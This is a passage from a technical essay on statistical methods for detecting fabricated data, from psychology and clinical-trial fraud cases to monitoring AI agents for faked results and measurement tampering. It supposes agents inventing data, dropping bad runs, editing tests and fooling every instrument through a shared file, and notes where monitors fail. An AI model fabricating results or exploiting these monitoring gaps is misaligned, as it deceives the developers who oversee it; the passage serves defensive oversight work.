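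Simonsohn measured how far these three figures scattered, which was 0.54. He divided that by the amount a standard deviation should vary, for which he used a slightly simpler formula, 25.11/√30 = 4.58. The result was 0.117, so the standard deviations differed from one another by only about 12% of the expected amount. He then had a computer simulate the experiment 100,000 times, with the same true standard deviation in every group. This assumption favours the authors, since real groups may have different true spreads, and that would push the sample figures further apart. Only 1.3% of the simulated experiments had standard deviations as similar as the published ones. (For three groups there is a shortcut that needs no simulation. The probability is about 1 − e^(−r²), where r is the ratio of 0.117, and this gives 1.4%.)

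A result of 1.3% is weak grounds for accusing anyone, but two other experiments in the same paper gave p-values of 0.053 and 0.026. When Simonsohn averaged the three ratios, only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had an average as low.

He designed the test after noticing the pattern, which makes a p-value look stronger than it is, so he checked the test on other papers. An earlier paper by Sanna and colleagues contained three experiments with between six and nine groups each, and standard deviations as similar as theirs would occur by chance less than once in 58 billion times. He also computed the ratio for small sets of groups in papers by Sanna and in a recent issue of a psychology journal. All 17 of Sanna's sets were at or below 25%, compared with 4 of the 39 others.

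Measurements of hot sauce may not follow a bell curve, so Simonsohn asked for the row-level data and repeated the simulation by *bootstrapping*. He adjusted for the differences in group averages, pooled the participants' results, and drew new groups from them at random, returning each result before drawing the next. This gave the simulated data the same shape as the real data. The probability was still only 0.00011. The row-level data also showed the highest and lowest values, which the summaries had left out. The gap between them was exactly 10 in all three groups of one experiment, and 76, 76 and 74 in another. This gap normally varies a lot between groups because extreme values depend on one or two people.

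Averages can also be too similar. Smeesters and a colleague gave 169 people a general-knowledge test under 12 conditions and predicted high scores in six and low scores in the other six. The six high averages ran from 11.43 to 12.07. With about 14 people in each group and a standard deviation of about 2.8 between individual scores, the averages should have a standard deviation of about 0.75 (2.8/√14), even if all six conditions have the same effect. The standard deviation was only 0.23 for the six high averages and 0.24 for the six low ones. Only 21 of Simonsohn's 100,000 simulations produced averages that close.

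The individual scores were also too evenly spread. The most common score appeared three times in nine of the 12 groups and only twice in the other three. Real scores bunch up more, and only 21 of 100,000 bootstrapped datasets were as even. This evidence was nearly independent of the first pattern, because the two had a correlation of only 0.16 in the simulations.

Smeesters told the investigating committee that he might have scored two of the questions incorrectly. Simonsohn replied that scoring errors add noise, and the problem was that the data had too little. Akst reports in *Another Victim of Suspicious Data* that Smeesters resigned after an investigation found evidence of misconduct in two of his papers. Sanna resigned too. Simonsohn's draft of *Just Post It* called both cases fraud, but the abstract of the version published in *Psychological Science* in 2013 calls them "suspected fraud".

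The check applies directly to AI experiments. Suppose an agent compares five training methods, runs each one from 15 random starting points, and reports a standard deviation of 0.8 points for all five. If a method's true standard deviation is 0.8, estimates from 15 runs should vary by about 0.15. The chance that one estimate falls between 0.75 and 0.85, and so rounds to 0.8, is about 26%. The chance that all five do is 0.26^5, or about 1 in 800, even if all five methods have the same true standard deviation.

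However, the developer should find out where the 0.8 came from before accusing the agent. Many reports calculate error bars from a formula instead of measuring them over repeated runs. For pass rates of 70%, 72% and 75% on 500 tasks, the standard formula gives error bars of 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9 points, so their similarity is not evidence of tampering. Runs of different methods may also resemble each other because they share the same starting points and training data, in which case the true probability would be higher than 1 in 800.

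### Baseline tables

Comparing standard deviations works best when a paper contains several similar groups. A randomised trial may have only two, but its baseline table compares them on perhaps ten or twenty rows. The patients have not yet been treated and were assigned to groups at random, so any difference between the groups should be due to chance. Carlisle, who audited the trials at *Anaesthesia*, based a test on this.

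For each row of a trial's baseline table, such as age or weight, Carlisle's method computes a p-value for the difference between the groups. In a trial with genuine data, these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about one in ten should be above 0.90. A value near 0 means the groups are surprisingly different, and a value near 1 means they are surprisingly alike. If nearly all the values are above 0.90, someone may have written the second column by making small changes to the first.

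The investigator then has to combine the rows. Suppose a table has ten rows, each with a p-value of 0.90. One method turns each p-value into a *z-score*, its position on a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since 90% of that curve lies below 1.28, each row gets a z-score of 1.28, and the ten add up to 12.8. If the rows are independent, the sum has a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16. Dividing 12.8 by 3.16 gives a combined Z of 4.05. A value that high would occur by chance about once in 40,000 trials.

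But baseline variables are seldom independent. Heavy patients tend to have higher blood pressure, so if both groups have the same average weight by chance, they will probably have similar average blood pressure too. Suppose every pair of z-scores has a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the sum is then 10, or 1 for each row, plus 0.5 for each of the 90 ordered pairs, which makes 55. The standard deviation is 7.42, and the combined Z falls to 1.73. Chance alone would produce a higher value in about one trial in 24. The printed table gives no correlations, so it can't show whether the variables are independent or correlated.

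The method's best-known success involved the trials of Yoshitaka Fujii, a prolific Japanese anaesthetist. In 2012 Carlisle analysed nearly 170 of his randomised trials and found that the baseline figures varied much less between groups than chance would produce. Journals eventually retracted 183 of Fujii's papers.

Proschan and Shaw used one of these papers to show how much depends on the correlations. Fujii had supposedly given each of 24 dogs one of three doses of a sedative. The table listed eight baseline measurements, and the groups matched remarkably well. For example, average heart rate was 141, 143 and 140 beats per minute, and each of three blood pressure measures was the same in all three groups.

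Proschan and Shaw added the squared z-scores for the eight differences between the first two groups and got 0.26. Honest data would give 8 on average. If the eight measurements are independent, the probability of a total that small is about 1 in 100,000. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 14%. Neither assumption is realistic, so Proschan and Shaw also tried a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, which they consider too high for any real experiment. The probability was then 0.55%, low enough in their view to justify an investigation.

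Rounding weakens the case further. The blood pressures are given as whole numbers, and with eight dogs per group, two averages that both round to 5 could differ by nearly one standard error. Allowing for typical rounding errors raises the probability from 1 in 100,000 to roughly 1 in 1,000, still assuming independence. A single table like this should make an editor ask questions, but chance became an absurd explanation only after a long series of Fujii's trials.

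The objection matters more when someone screens honest trials in bulk. Proschan and Shaw calculated how often their test would wrongly flag an honest trial if the investigator assumed the z-scores were independent and set the threshold for 5% false alarms. If the true correlation between the z-scores is 0.5, the rate is 15% with ten variables and 54% with 100. If the investigator instead assumes perfect correlation, the test hardly ever flags anything. Proschan and Shaw suggest assuming a correlation of 0.75, which is probably higher than the truth.

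### Automating the baseline test

Carlisle applied his method to 5,087 trials. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that a strict threshold flagged about 1.6% of the trials that journals had not retracted. In *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables in randomised controlled trials*, Barnett (2023) wrote a program that automatically finds, reads and tests the baseline table in a published paper.

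Barnett also replaced the p-values. His model divides the difference in each row by its standard error and tests whether these ratios as a whole scatter more or less than randomisation would make them. It flags a table if the estimated probability of abnormal scatter is above 95%. Unlike the older approach, it can use percentages, which make up about half of the data in baseline tables, as well as averages.

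He simulated 500 trials of each of several kinds and compared his model with a test of whether the p-values are evenly spread:

| Simulated trials | Flagged by the p-value test | Flagged by Barnett's model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, averages with little rounding | 6% | 0% |
| Honest, averages and percentages with heavy rounding | 21% | 3% |
| Honest, small groups and percentages only | 32% | 2% |
| Honest, skewed data such as length of hospital stay | 44% | 1% |
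| Groups made too different | 75% | 86% |
| Groups made too similar | 95% | 16% |

Barnett's model rarely flags honest tables, though it flagged 11% of them when the rows were strongly correlated. However, it misses five out of six tables in which the simulated forger copied half of the figures from one group to the other. Copying makes the groups too similar, which is harder to detect than too much difference. One row with a very large difference may be enough for a flag, but differences cannot fall below zero, so it takes many rows to show that they are too small. Barnett's remedy is to pool the tables of several trials by the same author. In the first ten trials of Yuhji Saitoh, another anaesthetist whose work Carlisle and colleagues had identified as problematic, the model flagged the tables with near certainty from the first trial onwards.

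He then ran the program on 2,245 published trials. It flagged 18.3% as too different and 3.6% as too similar. He checked the most extreme cases, and most were mistakes by the program or the authors. In one, the program had read "15,170 (7,213)" as three numbers. Some authors had labelled proportions as percentages, or had used the word "trial" for a study without randomisation. Some of the less extreme cases were harder to explain. In one, all twelve differences were smaller than 0.7 standard errors.

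If the row-level data are available, the investigator can avoid many of the disputed assumptions by shuffling whole patient records between the groups 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled groups agree as closely as the reported ones. Moving whole records preserves the correlations between variables, as well as the skew and rounding of the individual values. Simonsohn did much the same with Smeesters's test scores. Agreement that is rare among the shuffled groups can still be innocent, because some trials deliberately assign patients to keep the groups balanced.

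AI experiments have baseline tables whenever something is assigned at random. A company might let an agent compare two versions of a chatbot on 2,000 users, and the agent's report would list each group's average age and previous use. If the agent invented the users, the groups could easily match more closely than random assignment would usually produce. The same could happen with invented tasks if the agent claims to have divided 300 programming problems at random between an old prompt and a new one. The developer can check this split more easily than a journal editor could, because she probably has the real problems and can shuffle them herself.

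But the test covers only what happened before the treatment. If the agent assigns real users honestly and changes their ratings afterwards, the baseline table will show no sign of the tampering. An investigator has to look at the outcomes to catch it.

### Groups that differ too much

The usual sign of forgery so far has been too much agreement, but forged data can also agree too little, as in the diet trial with the odd final digits. Al-Marzouki and colleagues found that the two groups' baseline variances differed significantly for 16 of the 22 variables, and their baseline averages for 10. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one of each. The researchers concluded that no explanation other than fabrication was likely. Failed randomisation, for instance if doctors chose who got the diet, could also have made the groups differ, but it would not as easily explain the final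 digits.

*Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials* (Hujoel and Hujoel, 2026) applies a similar idea to results measured after treatment. A treatment is supposed to change the average, but earlier research has generally found that it changes the spread only slightly, so a trial whose two groups end up with very different spreads is unusual.

To compare the spreads of two groups, researchers first divide each group's standard deviation by its average, because larger measurements tend to vary more. They then take the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two results. Suppose a diabetes trial measures HbA1c, a percentage that reflects average blood sugar over several months. The treated group averages 7.0 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the control group averages 7.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The relative spreads are 0.10 and 0.20,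 and the logarithm of their ratio is ln(0.5), or about −0.69.

Hujoel and Hujoel estimated the normal range from 175 diabetes trials with plausible baseline tables. Nearly all honest results should fall between −0.54 and 0.47, so one group's relative spread can be up to about 1.6 to 1.7 times the other's. Their rule flags a trial if it falls outside this range and the difference is also statistically significant. The example above would meet both conditions with 20 patients in each group.

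The rule flagged 19 of 226 diabetes trials, or 8%. Quite a few of the 19 may be honest, because they tended to be small, and small trials produce more false alarms. In Hujoel and Hujoel's simulations of ordinary honest trials, the rule flagged between 6% and 10% of those with 20 patients per group, but at most 1% of those with 250. Hujoel and Hujoel found further problems in 18 of the flagged trials, but the most common one, in 13 trials, was an unsuitable or unnamed statistical test, which is also common in honest research.

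The rule also often misses the one kind of simulated fraud it was tested on, in which the forger deletes the patients who did worst on the treatment and replaces them with copies of the single best one. When the forger replaced half of the treated group, the rule flagged 35% of small trials and about 10% of large ones. In a large group, the best patient's result probably lies so far from the others that the copies keep the spread as wide as before. The rule became reliable in large trials only when the forger had replaced 90% of the group. It did flag a 2009 trial by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, with a p-value of about 3 in 10 trillion. An unusually small standard deviation was one of the first reasons people doubted that trial, and the scandal that followed led to more than 200 retractions.

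An agent can cheat the same way with training runs, by dropping the worst runs of its new method and reporting the best one several times. To detect this from the spread, the developer would need the normal range of spreads from her own experiments, because the range for diabetes doesn't apply to them. A better method can also have a smaller spread without any cheating, since a method that scores 98% has little room to vary. If she can get the individual scores, checking them for repeated values will expose the copies far more directly than the spread does.

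### Tables invented by language models

All of these tests start from a theory about what forgers get wrong. Another approach is to collect many forged tables and train a classifier to distinguish them from genuine ones. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) did this in *TAB-AUDIT* for papers on language technology. They took 1,012 recent papers by people and had GPT-4o write 976 papers on the same topics, with results tables but no experiments behind them. Three doctoral students who looked at 50 of the tables could barely tell the fake ones from the genuine ones. Their AUROC, the chance of rating a random fake table as more likely to be fake than a random genuine one, was 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

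GPT-4o's fake tables were too tidy. On average, 42% of their columns rose or fell steadily from top to bottom, compared with 19% in the human tables. They also repeated values more often and gave fewer decimal places. In human tables, one column is often the difference between two others, because researchers report how much they improved on an earlier method. GPT-4o's tables were less consistent in this way, with an average score of 0.24, compared with 0.50 for the human tables.

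Huang and colleagues add their own measure, which uses an older language model, such as GPT-2, to compute how unpredictable a table's digits are and how unpredictable its headings and row labels are. A language model that forges a table tends to produce very conventional headings, but the numbers are harder to get right, so the gap between the two measurements should be larger than in a real table.

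Using all the features, the best classifier had an AUROC of 0.987. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of human papers, it caught 93% of the fakes. On 197 papers by a newer model, GPT-5.2, none of which were used in training, the AUROC fell to 0.883, and the classifier caught only 22% at the same threshold. Someone who read only the AUROC would badly overestimate how useful the classifier is against fakes from a new model, and GPT-5.2 was itself an old model by late 2026.

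With GPT-2, the gap between numbers and headings had an AUROC of only 0.64 on its own. The shape of the tables, such as the number of rows and columns, reached 0.96. GPT-4o evidently produced tables of a characteristic size, and a forger could remove that clue by copying the layout of a real paper.

Such a classifier may also misjudge AI agents, because people wrote all the genuine papers in its training data and a language model wrote all the fabricated ones. It may have learned partly to recognise how language models lay out tables, whether or not the numbers are true. An honest agent that ran 80 experiments could then look just as suspicious as one that ran none. A developer would have to retrain the classifier on tables that the same agent wrote, some from experiments she had watched it run and others from experiments she knew had never happened.

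## Testing relations between variables, participants and sites

A forger can adjust one column at a time until its average, spread and final digits look right. Making the relations between columns look right takes much more work, because a dataset with 20 variables has 190 pairs of columns, each with its own correlation. Each person's values must also change believably from one visit to the next.

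### Columns that should move together

Suppose an agent reports how long six runs took, and the developer repeats the runs and times them herself. A longer output should take longer to write.

| Run | Output (thousands of words) | Minutes, timed by the developer | Minutes, reported by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 11 | 24 |
| 2 | 30 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 40 | 21 | 34 |
| 4 | 50 | 24 | 11 |
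| 5 | 60 | 31 | 31 |
| 6 | 70 | 34 | 21 |

The agent's six times are the same as the developer's, but in a different order. Both columns average 22.5 minutes and have a standard deviation of 9.1, so no test of the times alone can tell them apart. But the correlation between time and output length is 0.99 in the developer's data and 0.08 in the agent's. The agent reported that 50,000 words took 11 minutes and 20,000 words took 24.

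To compare two correlations, investigators usually apply the *Fisher transformation*, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), because the transformed values roughly follow a bell curve. Here the transformed values are 2.85 and 0.08. A transformed correlation from n pairs of values has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.58 for six runs. The difference between two such correlations has a standard error of 0.82, so the gap of 2.77 is 3.4 standard errors. The p-value is about 0.0007, although the approximation is rough with so few runs.

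With 190 pairs, about two would have p-values below 0.01 by chance even in honest data. An investigator can instead compare the whole table of correlations, or *correlation matrix*. She adds up the squared differences between one hospital's matrix and the matrix for all the others, then compares that total with the totals for groups of patients drawn at random from the other hospitals. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes research that both checked pairs within a hospital and compared the correlation structure between hospitals.

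People who invent data by hand often exaggerate relations they know exist. When 34 staff at two Iranian medical schools made up heights and weights for 40 students, 18 of the staff produced a correlation above 0.70, although the real one was 0.43. The staff also tended to invent a link between birth weight and length of pregnancy, which had almost no correlation in the records they were imitating.

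*Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019) tested whether such mistakes can identify individual forgeries by comparing 21 real datasets from the Stroop task with results invented by 28 people. In this task, participants name the colour of a word that may spell out a different colour. Slower people's response times also tend to vary more, and the forgers had trouble reproducing this pattern. The correlation between participants' average times and standard deviations separated invented data from real data with an AUROC of about 0.83, while final digits did no better than guessing. Crone and Green point out that the correlations varied far more among the invented datasets than among the real ones.

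Nineteen of the 28 forgers used random number generators, which did not consistently make their data harder to detect. The combined result of the tests of correlations, spreads and final digits was good at ranking datasets (AUROC 0.96), but its p-value was 0.003 or lower for every dataset, including all the real ones. The researchers therefore needed the real datasets as a standard, because the p-values taken at face value would have marked every real dataset as fabricated.

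An AI may fabricate data more convincingly than people do. If it can read honest records, it can use a few lines of code to estimate all 190 correlations and draw new records that reproduce them. It could still miss nonlinear relations, such as the effect of a time limit that cuts off every run at exactly 60 minutes.

### Records too far from the centre, or too close

A record can be unusual as a whole even if each value in it is ordinary. Suppose weight and waist size have a correlation of 0.8 among a trial's patients. One patient is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both. Another is 1.5 standard deviations above average in weight but 1.5 below average in waist size. The second patient's combination is very rare, although neither value is unusual on its own.

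The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a record lies from the centre of the data after allowing for correlations. For two variables with correlation r, where z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations from average, the squared distance is

D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

- above average on both: (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5
- above on one and below on the other: (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5

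If the data follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the probability of a distance of D or more is e^(−D²/2), which is 29% for the first patient and about 1 in 77,000 for the second.

Forged records can also lie too close to the centre. With 20 independent variables, D² averages 20. A forger who keeps every value within half a standard deviation of the mean produces a D² of at most 20 × 0.25 = 5, and only about 1 real record in 3,600 has a D² that low. The programs in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials* (Kirkwood and Hackshaw, 2011) therefore check for values too close to the means as well as too far from them.

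A record's distance from the centre of the data is unlikely to expose forgeries built from real records. In *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, fakes made from random numbers lay far from the real tumour samples on a plot of the main directions of variation, but fakes made by resampling or imputation clustered tightly with the real samples.

### Repeated measurements and copied records

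A real patient's blood pressure changes from visit to visit, but a forger may write readings that are too close to each other. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people rather than changes within the same person. Suppose patients' typical pressures have a standard deviation of 15, and each patient's readings vary around the typical value with a standard deviation of 8. The intraclass correlation is 225 / (225 + 64), or 0.78. If the standard deviation of each patient's readings is only 2, it rises to 0.98. In LaCour's survey data, each person's answers also changed too little over time.

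This measure would miss a forger who also makes the patients too similar to one another, because both variances shrink and their ratio may stay normal. Checking the two variances separately is safer.

Some forgers save effort by copying data. According to Crone and Green, three young researchers reported the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel after noticing anomalies in his data, such as many duplicated rows. Investigators concluded that he had fabricated data for 55 of his publications and 10 of his students' doctoral theses. *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication* (Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen, 2016) also highlights 15 duplicates among the 32 cells of a table that Stapel and a colleague published in 2008.

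The number of duplicates expected by chance depends on the number of rows and how precisely each variable is measured. Suppose 500 patients each have five independent measurements with 30 equally likely values. There are 24.3 million possible records (30⁵) and 124,750 pairs of patients, so the expected number of exact duplicates is only 0.005. A forger might hide copied records by changing one value in each, but about 0.75 pairs should agree on at least four of the five values by chance, so a single near-duplicate would be weak evidence of copying. Two patients who matched on nearly all 91 columns of a spreadsheet like the one Carlisle sorted would be much harder to explain by chance.

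Copied patterns can also appear in dates. *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia* reports an observational study whose organisers considered fabrication the highest risk to their data. They looked for centres that had enrolled several patients on the same day, or whose patients had the same pattern of follow-up visits. They also looked for centres with unusually few missing values.

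Exact duplicates in AI experiments can have an innocent cause. A program that starts from the same random seed may give the same result every time, so an agent that reports 40 identical scores might have forgotten to change the seed. The developer should still reject the claim of 40 independent runs.

### Comparing every site with the others

Central statistical monitoring compares each site in a clinical trial with the others to find sites whose data look different. In a trial with dozens of hospitals, data from the honest ones can serve as the reference for judging the rest. International rules for clinical trials now require monitors to look for possible data manipulation, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Detecting Fraud in Clinical Trials Using Statistical Data Monitoring* (2025).

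The software first runs a large set of standard tests on each site, comparing its averages, spreads, percentages and missing values with those of all the other sites. The tests may also count visits on weekends, when the clinic should have been closed. The type of variable determines which tests to run, so nobody has to guess how a forger might have cheated.

Honest sites also differ from one another, and a test that doesn't include these differences would flag too many of them. Desmet, Venet and colleagues account for them with a *mixed-effects model*, which treats each reading as the sum of an overall average, a shift shared by everyone at that site, and the patient's own variation. Suppose blood pressure averages 150 across a trial, patients at the same site have a standard deviation of 20, and one site with 100 patients averages 157. If every site should have the same average, the standard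 error is 20/√100 = 2, the gap is 3.5 standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.0005. But if the true averages of honest sites have a standard deviation of 4, the variance of this site's average is 4² + 2² = 20, so the standard error is about 4.5. The p-value is then about 0.12, and the site is no longer suspicious.

Hundreds of p-values per site are too many to read one by one, so the software combines them with a *geometric mean*, which is the nth root of the product of n values. For example, p-values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.0005 have a geometric mean of 0.05. If the four tests are independent, an honest site has a 0.0023 probability of getting a mean that low. Real tests are not independent, so the software gives less weight to highly correlated tests and estimates the final probability by resampling.

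The site's score is the negative base-10 logarithm of that final probability. A score of 1.3 corresponds to p = 0.05, and each additional point means a p-value ten times smaller. In the example, 0.0023 gives a score of 2.6. The US drug regulator, the FDA, has used this kind of score to rank sites, and recommends inspections only for larger sites with the highest ranks.

An average over hundreds of tests is best at finding a site whose data are wrong in many ways. Suppose a site has 838 independent tests, one with a p-value of 1 in 10 billion and the rest unremarkable. That one result would shift the average logarithm of the p-values by less than one standard deviation, so the combined score might not reveal it. An agent that changes only the final pass mark could therefore escape detection. Investigators should also look at the most extreme individual results, with a stricter threshold to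 account for the number of tests.

### A stroke trial with a known fraud

The Second European Stroke Prevention Study (ESPS2) ran from 1989 to 1995 and tested the drugs aspirin and dipyridamole in 7,040 patients at 60 centres. One centre had enrolled 438 patients, most of whom had the disease but never received the trial's treatments. The organisers discovered the fraud and excluded the centre.

de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, later reanalysed the database. The analyst did not know which centre was fraudulent, what it had done, or how extensive the fraud was. The software ran 838 tests on each centre and flagged five of the 60:

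| Centre | Patients | Score | Main reason for the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 113 | 5.0 | Older and sicker patients |
| B (fraudulent) | 438 | 4.14 | Too little variation, missing values, no minor side effects |
| C | 15 | 1.55 | Unusual laboratory results and many fatal strokes |
| D | 137 | 1.51 | More disability at the start, less correct drug use |
| E | 143 | 1.46 | More existing illness and a high dropout rate |

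The fraudulent centre ranked second, behind Centre A, which had an innocent explanation, so treating the score as proof of fraud would have meant accusing the wrong centre first. With 60 centres and a threshold of 0.05, one would expect about three flags by chance alone.

The forger tampered with blood samples as well as writing false numbers. Tests of blood proteins indicated that all the centre's samples were mixtures taken from a few people. As with the replica diamond, the instruments worked properly but measured the wrong thing. The swap was still detectable because the laboratory values varied too little for 438 people, both between patients and from one visit to the next.

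de Viron and colleagues also repeated the analysis on earlier versions of the database. With 20% of the fraudulent centre's data, its score was 1.15, too low for a flag. With 25%, in May 1991, it was 1.73 and the centre ranked fourth. By February 1992 it had risen to 2.88. The trial's own team began a detailed statistical assessment in June 1992 and confirmed the fraud a year later, so regular monitoring might have given them about a year's head start. However, they would have had to take a fourth-ranked centre seriously. The reanalysis also used cleaned data, which may have made the fraud easier to find, and most of the researchers worked for CluePoints, a company that sells this kind of monitoring.

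### Fabricated sites planted on purpose

A single success is little evidence of how often the method fails. TransCelerate BioPharma, a consortium of drug companies, tested statistical monitoring on a lung disease trial with 178 sites and 1,554 patients. Specialist doctors invented data for 43 patients at seven of the sites. A team of clinicians, statisticians and monitors then examined measures such as spreads, correlations, repeated values and visit dates, and wrote a rule for flagging sites. They tried it on four versions of the data that simulated trials of different sizes. The review *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) includes this experiment.

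| Version | Sites, roughly | Sites flagged | Fabricated sites found, of 7 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | 60 | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| 1A | 180 | 28 | 5 | 23 |
| 1 | 180 | 45 | 6 | 39 |

The versions that found more fabricated sites also raised more false alarms. In version 1, 39 of the 45 flagged sites were honest. Still, visiting those 45 sites instead of all 178 would have uncovered six of the seven fabricated ones. Each forger had invented only about six patients, which made the fabrication much harder to detect than at a centre with 438.

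Other results in the review are mixed. In a similar experiment with 22 sites, a test found one of three sites with fabricated data and raised one false alarm. A different method flagged only two of 180 sites in a trial with no known fabrication. One controlled study tested a simpler system, which picks sites that exceed preset limits. Monitors found a serious problem at 37 of the 42 sites it picked and at 34 of 42 comparable sites it had not picked. Cragg and colleagues concluded that no method had yet proved reliable enough for wider use in deciding which sites to visit.

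### What counts as a site for an AI

A developer who wants to use central monitoring on an AI has to choose what counts as a site. Sites could be separate runs, tasks, deployments with different customers, or copies of a model that work in parallel. The best choice is a grouping in which some groups are probably free of tampering. For example, she should compare tasks if she suspects that an agent tampers only when the tests are hard to pass, or deployments if she suspects that one customer's instructions encourage tampering.

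There may be plenty of data for these tests. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) recorded 1,300 runs over 20 long programming tasks, about 65 per task. An AI judge helped score each run for suspicion, with 0 for honest work, about 0.3 for a first step such as probing the checking program, and 0.85 or more for submitted work that deliberately bypassed the checks. A developer could look for tasks on which these scores, run times, error rates and the number of edits to test files all differ from the usual pattern.

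She would have to allow for ordinary differences, because a difficult task can make results look odd, just as older patients did at the stroke centre. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, did this by comparing runs with and without reward hacking only when the model, type of task, amount of data and prompt were the same. Within these groups, agents that hacked tended to mark more of their experiments as worth keeping (AUROC 0.76).

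Central monitoring assumes that most sites are honest. De Viron and colleagues warn that it may miss a problem that affects more than about 20% of the data, such as a measuring device that is wrong at every centre. In *BAITBENCH*, two AI judges both labelled 681 of the 1,258 runs (54%) as reward hacking. Not all reward hacking is tampering, but a similar rate of tampering would undermine central monitoring.

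Suppose 60 copies of an agent do similar work. Honest copies report success on 70% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between copies, and tampering copies report 95% with the same standard deviation. The effect of each additional tamperer is easy to calculate:

- If one copy tampers, it lies 5 standard deviations above the others.
- If 30 tamper, the average rises to 82.5% and the standard deviation to about 13.5 points, so a typical tamperer is less than 1 standard deviation from the average.
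- If 54 tamper, the average is 92.5%, and the six honest copies are now the outliers, about 2.5 standard deviations below it.
- If all 60 tamper, no copy stands out.

A mixed-effects model makes the second case worse, because it treats the large spread between copies as an ordinary difference between sites.

Copies of an AI are more likely than hospitals to tamper in the same way, because the copies share the same training and often the same instructions, whereas hospitals employ different people, most of whom have no wish to commit fraud. Adding a different model only partly solves this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.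 *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models and found that both models in a pair wrongly accepted 13.3% of false claims. These studies measured mistakes, not tampering, but a shared tendency to tamper would also weaken any check that relies on disagreement.

The developer can add groups that she knows are honest, such as runs that she watched step by step, and compare every other copy with those groups instead of with the average of all copies. This can work even if every unwatched copy tampers, provided that the watched runs cover tasks of the same kind and difficulty.

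## Using several measurements of the same outcome

Central monitoring compares many runs, copies or hospitals. An investigator with only one run can compare that run's measurements with each other if several of them record the same outcome. In the vault, the camera, the scale and a hardness tester should agree on whether the diamond is still there. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

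### How often tampering causes a disagreement

Suppose the diamond is gone and an AI tries to fool all three instruments. Each attempt works with probability 0.8, independently of the other two.

- all three attempts work: 0.8³ = 0.512
- none works: 0.2³ = 0.008
- some work and others fail: 1 − 0.512 − 0.008 = 0.480

The AI escapes notice in 51% of cases and leaves a contradiction in 48%. With six instruments, it would escape in only 26%.

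But if all the instruments send their readings to one file and the AI can edit that file, it can change all the readings at once and keep them consistent. Adding more instruments that use the same file doesn't help detect this. Training may even push an AI towards this kind of tampering, because penalising contradictory readings favours methods that avoid contradictions.

The developer should therefore choose measurements that would fail for different reasons, rather than collect as many as she can. For a coding agent, three sets of tests are little better than one if they are all in a folder that the agent can edit. It would be safer to combine the tests in the folder with a score that she computes herself on another machine and complaints from users a week later, because corrupting all three would take three quite different acts.

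Faults can also make instruments disagree. If each of the three has a 1% chance of a fault on any given day, their readings will conflict on about 3% of days even without tampering.

### Errors that every measurement shares

Developers often use several AI models as judges and average their scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses what happens when the judges make similar mistakes. If J judges have equally variable errors, with an average correlation of ρ between them, their average is only as accurate as that of J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges, and even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two.

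Shared errors do more damage when an AI writes many answers and submits the one the judges like best, since this favours answers they overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove that, if large errors are no more common than on a bell curve, the expected overrating is at most √(2v ln K), where K is the number of answers and v is the variance of the judges' average error. Any constant bias adds to this. Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of 1 point and the AI picks from 100 answers. With ten independent judges, v is 0.1 and the limit is about 1 point, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.55 and the limit is 2.3 points.

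Disagreement between the judges can't reveal the shared part of their errors. If three judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three overrated it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that the developer needs outside information, which they call an anchor. A single imperfect anchor isn't enough, because its own mistakes look the same as a mistake that all the judges share. If the anchor gives the answer a 5, either the judges or the anchor could be wrong. Two anchors whose errors are independent solve this problem on average over many answers. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work differently, such as an exact checking program and a separate judge, rather than two similar language models.

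Physical instruments can have anchors too. Li and Vavrek (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, consider radiation detectors that inspectors might use to verify arms-control agreements. The inspector runs the field detector through a random sequence of settings, does the same with a reference copy that has never left the laboratory, and compares the results. Even untampered detectors differ slightly because of manufacturing and wear, but the comparison still detected a realistic attempt at tampering.

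### The 2023 benchmark

Roger and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research looked inside a model for signs of tampering that leaves no disagreement between the measurements. Their 2023 benchmark is old, but it sets out the problem unusually clearly.

The benchmark's *trusted set* contains easy examples, in which people can rule out tampering, so the measurements always match the outcome. Its *untrusted set* contains harder examples, for which the developer has the measurements but not the outcome. In a *real positive*, every measurement is positive and the outcome did occur. A detector has to score real positives above fake ones without any examples labelled as fake.

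There are four datasets:

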